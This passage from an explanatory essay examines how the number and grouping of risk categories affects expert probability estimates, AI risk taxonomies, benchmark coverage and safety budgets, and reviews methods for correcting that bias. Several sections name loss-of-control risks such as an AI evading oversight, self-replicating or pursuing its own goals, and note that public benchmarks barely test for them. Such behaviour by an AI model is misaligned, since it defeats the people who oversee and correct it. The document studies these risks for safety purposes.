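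The language model's answers were also less consistent than the experts' in one respect. An AI system that can complete a harder hacking task should be at least as useful to an attacker, but the language model sometimes estimated a smaller effect for the more capable system. Murray and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been more consistent because they saw all the tasks together.

In two of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was lower with current AI than without it. According to the language model, AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average damage by cutting off the most expensive attacks. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how the language model expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for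 decisions.

Language models sometimes give higher answers than people. *Scalable Delphi (2026)*, which proposes a way to evaluate panels of language models, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but tended to be higher.

Murray and colleagues tested whether their estimator could recognise difficult tasks, whether its answers changed sensibly with stronger attackers or defences, and whether two sets of hacking tasks led to similar results. The results from the two sets were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. None of these tests changed the number of steps in an attack, so they don't show whether a language model's probabilities depend on how someone divides the question. The prompts in the cyber study also included an instruction to break each hacking task into steps before answering, so the model's answers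 may depend partly on divisions it made itself.

Such a test would be easier with a language model than with people. Researchers could ask for the probability that a whole attack succeeds, then divide the attack into five steps and ask for the probability of each, and then do the same with ten steps. They would start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. If the product of the step probabilities fell as the number of steps rose, the model would have the same weakness that Yudkowsky attributes to people.

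## Which AI risks are catalogued in detail, and whether attention follows

The evidence so far covers how likely experts think a risk is. The remaining claim is that detailed catalogues of familiar harms draw funding, testing and regulation away from vaguely described catastrophes. Counts of categories only partly fit this claim. It is harder to check whether attention follows the categories, because people also add categories in response to laws and incidents.

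### Counts in frameworks and governance documents

Slattery and colleagues counted how often each subdomain of the Domain Taxonomy appears in 65 source frameworks, which contain 1,612 entries in total. No framework covers all 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 19. Dividing a subdomain's entries by the number of frameworks that mention it roughly measures how finely those frameworks divide it. Toxic content, for example, has about 129 entries in about 21 frameworks, an average of about six per framework.

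The last column of the table comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover each subdomain. The documents are laws, standards and similar texts from AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of frameworks | Entries per framework that mentions it | Rank in governance documents |
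|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | 15 | Bottom five |
| Toxic content | 8% | 33% | 6 | Middle |
| Security vulnerabilities | 7% | 37% | 5 | Top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | 4 | Top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 4 | Middle |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% | 4 | Middle |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% | 3 | Bottom five |
| Power centralization | 4% | 41% | 2 | Bottom five |
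| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% | 2 | Middle |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 57% | 2 | Middle |
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% | 2 | Top five |
| Lack of transparency | 3% | 33% | 2 | Top five |
| Loss of human agency | 3% | 33% | 2 | Middle |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% | 1 | Bottom five |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 1 | Middle |
| AI welfare and rights | Under 1% | 3% | Too few to estimate | Bottom five |

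The frameworks divide catastrophic risks at least as finely as familiar harms. Those that mention AI pursuing its own goals or dangerous capabilities average about four entries on each, twice as many as for privacy or discrimination. The subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks averages only about two, although it covers everything from cheap malware to pathogens. A few very long frameworks can raise these averages.

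Multi-agent risks are an extreme case of a subject that most researchers overlook and a few catalogue in great detail. About three of the 65 frameworks mention these risks, with some 15 entries each. AI welfare appears in about two frameworks.

Power centralization appears in 41% of frameworks, more than security vulnerabilities (37%) or lack of transparency (33%), and was the second most common top concern among the 272 experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed. Yet it is among the five subdomains that governance documents cover least, while security and transparency are among the five they cover most.

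Governance failure, which the table leaves out, also ranks in the top five, but an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model handled this category too poorly for the result to be usable. The model also tended to overstate the coverage of documents that used governance-related language. In the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository team and its partners at Georgetown compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. Most of the archive is American proposals, many of which never became law, so the ranking is a rough guide to what American lawmakers write about, not to what rules exist worldwide.

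*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 forum post, used fewer documents but a stricter standard. Its author scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for a risk the instrument doesn't mention to 3 for one with provisions and enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score of 1 for a risk that is only mentioned. Economic and societal risks scored close to zero, which agrees with the low ranks of power centralization and the devaluation of human effort. Companies' own policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that counts of mentions overstate how much the instruments require anyone to do about a risk.

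### How one taxonomy reached 314 categories

The number of categories can also depend on multiplication. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracts 314 risk categories from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It groups them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. The largest of the four, legal and rights-related risks, contains 145 of the original categories. Harmful content has 79, societal risks 52, and system and operational risks 38.

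For discrimination, the researchers paired each discriminatory activity with each protected characteristic, such as race, age or disability. With 20 characteristics, this produced 60 categories, which implies three activities. Listing the activities and characteristics separately would have produced 23. For privacy, they paired types of violation with types of personal data, which produced 72 categories.

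As a result, privacy and discrimination make up 42% of the 314 categories, but only 9% of the 45 broader ones and 12.5% of the 16 above those. Someone who divided a budget equally among the categories would spend more than four times as much on privacy and discrimination with the 314-category list as with the 45-category one. The researchers acknowledge that companies don't usually tackle each of the 72 privacy categories separately, but argue that going through them can still help a company think about the problem. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating every category as equally important.

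The list also has few catastrophic risks partly because of which documents the researchers chose. They wanted prohibitions they could compare with binding laws, so they mostly used rules about what customers may do with a model. They deliberately left out responsible scaling policies, in which developers discuss catastrophic risks most directly and track a model's capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking to decide whether to release it. The 314 categories therefore can't show that developers neglect catastrophic risks.

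Naming a risk in a regulation doesn't always create a duty to address it. EU regulations mention 23 of the 45 broader categories, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. Most of the other mentions are in recitals, which explain a law's purpose but aren't legally binding. The researchers suggest that lawmakers often choose restrictions that companies can comply with.

Tests can follow a taxonomy more directly. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) presents a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, built on the same 314 categories. If a benchmark had the same number of questions for each category, 42% of its questions would be about privacy and discrimination. A model's average score would then depend heavily on the decision to split those topics into more categories than others.

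### The EU Code of Practice and public benchmarks

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act starts from four severe, systemic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and loss of control. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, explain that developers must also identify potential harms themselves, before and during development. This duty leaves room for risks outside the four, much as a catch-all category does. The Code also gives a non-exhaustive list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities (ways a model tends to behave) to evaluate.

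Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to find out how well such benchmarks cover the Code's categories. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and the team used the language model that agreed best with the experts to classify the rest. The Code doesn't say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the team also worked that out. The table shows the results for the four risks.

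| Systemic risk | Capabilities and propensities assigned to it | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 5 | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN risks | 4 | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 5 | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 7 | 844 | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure overstates how well loss of control is covered. Of the 844 questions on it, 813 were in the category "misalignment with human intent", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The other 31 covered power-seeking (15), a model's ability to reason about itself (11) and autonomy (5). None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

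The 88.2% for manipulation is also misleading. Most of these questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. The classification treats a wrong answer as a hallucination and hallucination as part of manipulation, so a question about chemistry or law can count as a test for manipulation. Only 642 of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

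Loss of control has more components than any of the other three risks but the fewest benchmark questions, so a finely divided risk can have hardly any public tests. This doesn't disprove the idea that attention follows detail, because researchers wrote these benchmarks before the Code existed and assigned the components afterwards.

The choice of benchmarks also limits how far the study's findings apply to testing as a whole. MMLU and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplied 89% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but they didn't include these tests among the six benchmarks they studied. They also left out confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo because these aren't part of a standard public record. The study therefore shows a gap in six well-known benchmarks,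 and developers may test for loss of control much more than its results suggest.

### Which catastrophic risks are coarse

Some catastrophic risks are divided very finely. Responsible scaling policies single out biological and cyber capabilities for tracking. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started from 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. The Code's list breaks the behaviour of a dangerous AI system into parts such as long-term planning, self-replication and evading oversight, each of which could be tested separately.

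Gradual loss of human influence is catalogued in much less detail. It might happen as companies, courts and governments hand decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. In the Domain Taxonomy it falls mainly under loss of human agency, which has about two entries per framework. Competitive dynamics, which could drive the process, has about one. Chin's framework in the MIT AI Risk Repository is an exception, because it describes catastrophic risks, including gradual loss of control, by seven attributes such as intent and reach.

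All 22 capabilities and propensities in the Code describe an AI model, though the Code also covers how the setting in which people use a model affects the risk. Testing a model can show whether it will copy itself onto another computer, but not whether a ministry still has officials who could do the work without it. Power centralization is hard to test for in the same way, because the danger lies in who controls the systems and may be the same however well the systems behave.

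The coarse categories are therefore mostly the ones that researchers can't test by examining a single model, whether or not the harm would be catastrophic. This also fits the low ranks of multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. It fits environmental harm less well, because researchers can measure a data centre's electricity use. Lawmakers' priorities must therefore matter too.

### Whether money follows categories

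Experiments on how people allocate and choose offer some evidence about cause. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked people to divide money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over future periods and choose items from a menu. In each case, people tended to spread their choices evenly across groups, so the way the options were grouped affected what they chose. The effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with strong preferences.

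In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments based on Study 4, in which people picked sweets from bowls, and found that the grouping didn't reliably affect their choices. They don't dispute that partition dependence exists. Their results suggest that arranging objects into groups may affect choices less than asking people to fill in an amount for each category on a form.

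*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes such allocations as a compromise between people's own preferences and a tendency to give every option the same amount. With financial aid, that tendency may partly reflect a wish to be fair. A safety team has no such reason to spend equally on fraud and bioweapons, because risks are not owed fair treatment. But if each risk has its own staff, managers may still want to treat the staff fairly.

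The formula for probabilities can also describe a budget, with preferences in place of beliefs. In a hypothetical example, a company has $10 million for safety tests on the Code's four systemic risks, and its head of safety would prefer to spend 40% on loss of control. With w at 0.3, loss of control gets 28% + 7.5%, or about $3.6 million. Dividing each of the other three risks into five, which makes 16 rows, lowers its share to 28% + 1.9%, or about $3 million. That is a reduction of about $560,000. If the head of safety had firmer views and w were 0.1, the reduction would be about $190,000.

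Research on company budgets is consistent with the idea that attention follows detail, but doesn't prove it. In one experiment, executive MBA students gave a health care unit a smaller share of the budget when the form split the rest of the company into more units, but the company was fictional. The conglomerates in Scharfstein's study also seemed to spread money too evenly, though office politics could explain that. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with AI safety budgets.

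How risks are categorized may affect regulation less than it affects budgets, because lawmakers can add a section on fraud without removing one on loss of control. But lawmakers have limited time and staff, which could force similar trade-offs.

### Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another

Critics of AI safety research often make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All groups then rated various outcomes of AI.

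Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. The best evidence that it distracts from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

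People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. These experiments suggest that coverage of imagined catastrophes needn't make readers care less about bias or job losses, though Domino and Weedon may be right that such catastrophes dominated public discussion in September 2026.

The answer format could have hidden some competition between risks, because people rated each kind separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and the participants didn't control budgets or write laws.

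The main result also does not test whether detailed lists of present harms draw attention away from catastrophes. However, one group read headlines about present harms, and the data are public, so other researchers could check whether those headlines lowered concern about existential risk. That check would test the effect of the headlines' subject, not the effect of dividing harms into finer categories.

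*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that stories about future risks distract individuals, but leaves open whether such stories affect funding, expertise and public institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. An institution might neglect a risk that everyone who works there cares about if no one has the job of dealing with it.

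### Categories that follow incidents and laws

Some risks could have both detailed categories and more attention because the harm has already happened many times. Repeated incidents give researchers examples to sort, lawyers cases to argue and testers something to measure. The categories would then be a result of attention, and adding more of them for a neglected risk might achieve little.

This certainly happened with some frameworks. Two of the frameworks added to the MIT AI Risk Repository in December 2025 took their categories from real incidents, one from 499 involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. The 60 discrimination categories in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* exist because policies had already named the protected characteristics. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise suggests that laws may cover some risks more because suitable legal or technical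 tools already exist for them.

Incidents explain only part of the pattern, though. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, has 988 incidents classified under the Domain Taxonomy. The five subdomains with the most incidents are shown below.

| Subdomain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of entries in the source frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% | 9% |
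| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 115 | 12% | 6% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 11% | 3% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 84 | 9% | 6% |
| Total | 750 | 76% | 29% |

Lack of capability or robustness ranks first in both columns, as the reverse explanation predicts. But these five subdomains contain about three quarters of the incidents and less than a third of the entries. Researchers have used theory to subdivide many risks that have few known cases, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

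Fraud is another poor fit, because it is common in incident reports but isn't among the five most covered subdomains in governance documents. In a later count by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, it made up 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, and malicious actors were behind 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. Lawmakers may see less need for an AI law about fraud because it was illegal long before AI. AGORA contains only documents that directly address AI, so it excludes those older laws.

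Comparisons like these are rough. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that each incident is assigned only one risk domain, even if it involves several, and that the governance data lean towards the United States. People also report only what they notice. A fake video of a celebrity selling investments is easy to recognise as an AI incident, while a slow decline in officials' ability to check an AI system's advice may never produce a specific event to report.

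Categories can also affect which incidents people count. The AI Incident Database uses an older version of the Domain Taxonomy, with 23 subdomains, from before the MIT team added multi-agent risks. If two trading systems set off a crash by reacting to each other, the crash would have to go under another heading, such as lack of robustness. Someone searching the database for multi-agent incidents would find none, and might conclude that the risk was only theoretical.

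Influence between taxonomies and attention can therefore run in both directions. Protected characteristics in existing policies became categories in a taxonomy, which then became the basis for a benchmark. If developers train their models to do well on that benchmark, risks that already had rules will also get more engineering work. A risk without rules or incidents gets into the tests only if somebody deliberately adds it.

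The addition of multi-agent risks as a category in 2025 offers one way to test whether a new category attracts attention. If it does, documents written after 2025 should mention these risks more often than earlier documents do, and the increase should be larger than growth in the use of interacting AI systems can explain. The ranking can't show this yet, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current *AI Governance Map* uses documents collected up to March 2026, most of which lawmakers probably wrote before the category existed. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give safety teams the same risk descriptions, grouped into few categories for some teams and many for others, and ask each team to divide a real testing budget among the risks.

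## Methods for correcting the effect of categories

Researchers who suspect that the number of categories has affected experts' answers can correct the answers with a formula or ask the questions differently. Neither approach reveals risks missing from the list, so researchers also need ways to search for them.

### Working back from an answer to a belief

Solved for the belief, the weighted-average formula becomes

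belief = (answer − w/n) / (1 − w).

If w is 0.3 and there are five categories, an answer of 13% implies a belief of (13 − 6)/0.7 = 10%. The table shows the implied belief for other assumed values of w.

| Assumed w | Belief implied by an answer of 13% | Belief implied by an answer of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 10% | −1.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | −10% |

A negative probability is impossible, so a negative result shows that the assumed w is too high for that expert. Nothing in the 13% column would reveal such an error. The correction has the least effect on answers close to the equal share. For example, the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. Catastrophe was one of five severity levels, so the equal share was 20%, and correcting with a w of 0.3 would raise their answer only to 22.1%.

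Taking the strength of the pull from another study is risky because it can differ between groups. Suleymanov fitted the power formula to an experiment in which people gave probabilities for the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The best-fitting λ was 0.23 for customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and 0.69 for students at Berkeley. If an AI expert gives loss of control 12.4% and four other causes 21.9% each, the expert's implied belief about loss of control is about 10% with the students' λ and 2% with the customers' λ.

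The best value also depended on the form. The next table shows the students' values and what each would imply about the AI expert. These values rest on the assumption that the students believed the true probabilities for a fair coin.

| Rows on the students' form | Best-fitting λ | Belief implied by the expert's 12.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (each number of heads from 0 to 10) | 0.82 | 11% |
| 5 (0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads) | 2.17 | 16% |
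| 3 (0–4, 5 and 6–10 heads) | 0.05 | 0.0003% |
| 2 (one number of heads, or any other) | 0.70 | 10% |

Suleymanov also shows how to estimate beliefs and λ together. The researcher asks a separate yes-or-no question about every possible outcome, assumes that λ is the same for all of them, and finds the value that makes the implied beliefs sum to 100%. These beliefs fitted the students' answers on the 11-row form better than the true probabilities did, with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.1. They still overestimated the chance of exactly five heads and of extreme results, because the correction recovers what people believe, including their mistakes.

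This method needs a partition, so it wouldn't work on the overlapping rows of the Domain Taxonomy.

### Estimating the pull from differences between answers

Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction for quantities such as prices or losses. In the weighted-average model, every answer to a yes-or-no question contains the same equal-share part, w/2, so subtracting one answer from another removes it.

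In an invented example, an expert estimates next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud. The expert believes there is a 20% chance of losses below $10 billion, a 50% chance of losses below $20 billion and a 90% chance of losses below $50 billion. With w at 0.3, the expert answers 29%, 50% and 78%. Subtracting adjacent answers gives 21% for losses between $10 billion and $20 billion, and 28% for losses between $20 billion and $50 billion. These add up to 49%, which is also the difference between 78% and 29%. The differences add up in this way wherever the analyst sets the boundaries between ranges, which is the idea behind interior additivity.

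The expert's beliefs are 30% and 40%, so both differences are too small, but the analyst can still get the right ratio from them without knowing w. To find w, the analyst can ask directly about losses between $10 billion and $20 billion. The expert answers 36%, which is 15 points above the 21% from subtraction. This gap equals w/2, so w is 0.3.

Real answers also vary randomly. If each has a standard deviation of five points, this estimate of w has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an analyst would need many such questions. Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support their model, but say the evidence that the correction works is preliminary.

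The method is also harder to use for causes than for amounts. An analyst could ask about "cyberattacks" and then about "cyberattacks or biological weapons", and subtract the first estimate from the second. But the longer description may remind the expert of new dangers, which would also affect the difference.

### Carry-over from earlier answers

Experts who fill in a long survey may stay close to the numbers they have just written. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model each answer as a mixture of the expert's belief, partition dependence and two earlier answers. A simplified version with one earlier answer is

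answer = (1 − w − a) × belief + w/n + a × earlier answer,

where a is the strength of the carry-over. Suppose w and a are both 0.2, the form has five categories, and the expert believes a risk has a 10% chance. If the expert's previous answer was 40%, the next one is 6% + 4% + 8% = 18%. If the previous answer was 2%, the next one is 10.4%. An analyst who corrected only for equal shares would turn these answers into 17.5% and 8%, which are even further apart.

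Prava and colleagues used their model to estimate these biases in two sets of expert judgments. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even when the questionnaire was carefully designed, so they recommend correcting the answers statistically as well. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that few if any existing methods of reducing bias are especially suitable for surveys.

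If a survey asks about each risk once, in the same order for everyone, researchers can't separate experts' beliefs from carry-over between questions. Designers of AI surveys could at least randomise the order of the risks. This wouldn't remove carry-over, but it would stop the same risk from always following the most alarming one.

### Asking about the whole and the parts separately

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reviews ways to reduce bias when analysts elicit judgments. It classifies subadditive judgment as easy to correct, because people readily accept that the probabilities of an event's parts must add up to the probability of the whole. It classifies the effect of splitting a category and the tendency to give all events similar probabilities as difficult to correct. If an expert rescales nine probabilities so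 that they sum to 100%, they may still be biased towards one ninth.

One suggested correction for subadditive judgment is to ask experts for the ratios between the parts and apply them to the probability of the whole. For example, an expert might give weapons and cyberattacks a total of 12%. If the expert thinks cyberattacks are three times as likely as autonomous weapons, and biological weapons twice as likely as autonomous weapons, then cyberattacks get 6%, biological weapons 4% and autonomous weapons 2%. Because the total is set separately, adding another part can't raise it.

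To reduce experts' tendency to spread probability evenly across categories, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend that experts rank the events before judging ratios, and judge broad categories before dividing them. They prefer ratios to the method in the Delphi study, where experts were asked to distribute points. These recommendations are professional advice more than tested results, because Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite no experiment for them when discussing how to elicit probabilities.

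Under the weighted-average formula, judging broad categories first can keep a category's total from rising when it is split. The hypothetical expert who believes loss of control has a 10% chance reports 13% when it is one of five causes, and a total of 23.7% when it is split into five rows. If the expert first divides probability among the five causes and then divides the 13% among the parts of loss of control, the total stays at 13% however many parts there are. The remaining three-point error comes from the number of broad categories, which somebody still has to choose.

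Experts asked only for a total may overlook routes that a detailed list would have brought to mind. A survey could show everyone the list and then ask for a single probability. Asking for a probability both before and after showing the list would help measure the effect of the reminder, although carry-over from the first answer would probably make the effect look too small.

### Using several forms

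Montibeller and von Winterfeldt repeat MacGregor's advice to decompose a very uncertain quantity in several ways and have several people estimate each part. If an expert's answer is a weighted average of their belief and an equal share for each row, two forms are enough to calculate w, the weight on the equal share. Suppose an expert gives loss of control 13% on a form with five rows and 8.4% on a form that splits the other four causes into 20. The equal shares are 20% and 4.8%, so w is 4.6/15.2, or about 0.3, and the expert's belief is about 10%.

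An expert who remembers the first answer may try to keep the second consistent with it. If the second answer moves halfway towards the first, to 10.7%, the calculation gives a w of only 0.15 and a belief of 11.8%. Consistent answers on two forms are therefore weak evidence that the form had no effect.

Giving different forms to different experts avoids this problem but requires many participants. The Delphi experts' answers on dangerous capabilities had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With 60 experts per form, the standard error of the gap between the two averages would be about five points, larger than the gap of 4.6 points in the example. Researchers would need about 550 experts per form for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. A study with fewer experts could look for larger effects, or compare many risks at once.

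Averaging the answers from different forms makes the result depend less on any one designer's choices, but it doesn't remove the effect of the categories. The invented expert's answers of 13%, 8.4% and 23.7% average 15%, not 10%. Combining answers is harder still when each expert uses different categories. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses this problem.

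### Letting experts build the categories

Experts who draw up their own list of categories know what each one means and can avoid divisions they consider arbitrary. But studies reviewed by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found that both experts and laypeople think of only a small part of the possibilities and overestimate how complete their lists are. They tend to list the possibilities they already consider most likely. Time pressure and limited memory shorten the lists further.

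Groups produce better and more varied ideas when their members first write ideas down alone than when they brainstorm together. A facilitator can then collect the ideas on notes or a screen, so that nobody has to wait for a turn or worry about how others will judge a strange suggestion.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a procedure, used in a large study of nuclear power plant risks, that keeps some of this independence. Experts discussed an issue, studied it separately, and met again to compare their approaches but not their probabilities. Analysts then asked each expert individually for probabilities. The experts discussed their disagreements and could revise their answers, but they didn't have to agree. The analysts then averaged the answers. For AI, each expert could choose how to divide a catastrophe into routes, as long as everyone also estimated the same clearly defined total.

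### Searching for omitted hazards

Correcting for equal shares can worsen the error caused by an omission. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed three branches from the car fault tree, students put 14% under "all other problems" instead of about 47%. The shortened tree had four rows, so with w at 0.3 the correction would lower the 14% to 9%. The formula assumes that people know what belongs in each category, but these students had forgotten most of the problems that belonged under "all other problems."

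One method is to search systematically for missing branches before anyone estimates probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors work through a taxonomy with four main headings: an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. The taxonomy has five levels, and the most detailed ones are deliberately incomplete, so assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system, drawing on incident reports, the AI Risk Repository and catalogues from other fields. For example, the phishing entry in MITRE ATT&CK might lead them to add a hazard in which an AI system writes deceptive messages for individual victims.

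Several exercises are meant to bring up less obvious hazards:

- Assessors imagine one feature of the system at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same.
- They consider harm from a system that does something dangerous well, and harm from one that does something useful badly.
- They look for pairs of features that are more dangerous together.
- They trace causes forward to possible harms, and start from harms and work back to possible causes.

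Working backward from a harm could help with the problem of long chains, because the team looks for several ways the harm could happen. A team that starts with a power cut may find routes that a team starting with a model's hacking skills would miss.

Assessors give each scenario one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, which differ by factors of ten. The summary for each group of features uses the highest risk level among its scenarios, not the sum, so listing the same danger twice doesn't raise the result. But granularity can still matter. If assessors divide a scenario with a 1-in-50 chance into ten equally likely versions, each has a 1-in-500 chance and falls into a lower likelihood level, although the total risk hasn't changed. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, but the highest single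 chance is still 1 in 1,000. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice that there are 100 of them.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples provided, and that no current method fully deals with unknown unknowns. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked its structured approach, but their approval doesn't show that it helps assessors find more hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of its coverage to future work. Researchers could begin by removing some known hazards from the taxonomy and counting how many the assessors rediscover.

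Experts still need a catch-all category for the remaining probability after a search for missing causes. Asking them to name specific omissions first may help, but the causes they name are no longer unknown, and the rest of the category is as hard to judge as before.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability of AI catastrophe hides how little experts know. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Someone judging from the visible sides might give a star a probability of 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the strength of the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star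 is 4/6.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is

C / (C + N).

A 25% probability of catastrophe could mean 25% support for a catastrophe, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn points out that two groups with very different probabilities could have the same Belief, meaning the same support for a catastrophe, and disagree only about the evidence against it. Policymakers could distinguish these cases by asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability.

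In principle, this means experts don't have to spread their ignorance across the rows of a form. The expert who reports 13% for loss of control on a form with five categories and 8.4% on one with 21 could instead report 7% for, 63% against and 30% ignorance on both. Belief would be 7%, Plausibility 37% and the implied probability 10%, and nobody would have to estimate w.

This method only works if experts can report the three numbers accurately. Because they are filling in three rows, their answers might lean towards one third each. With w at 0.3, the expert would report 14.9%, 54.1% and 31%, which implies a probability of 22%. Lohn has no experimental evidence on how accurately people report these numbers, and notes that analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. A detailed list could still raise Belief by reminding experts of evidence, and an expert who has overlooked a danger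 may report too little ignorance.

Researchers would also lose a useful check, because the Beliefs in two opposite events can correctly add up to less than 100%, as they do for the die (1/6 for a star and 2/6 against). Some people who gave low probabilities to both claims about alcohol and gasoline may have been reporting the strength of their evidence. If a survey doesn't make clear which quantity to report, researchers can't tell whether a total below 100% is a mistake or an honest statement of ignorance.

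Combining experts' judgments also requires choosing a rule. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign their remaining certainty to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the remainder instead represents each expert's ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.
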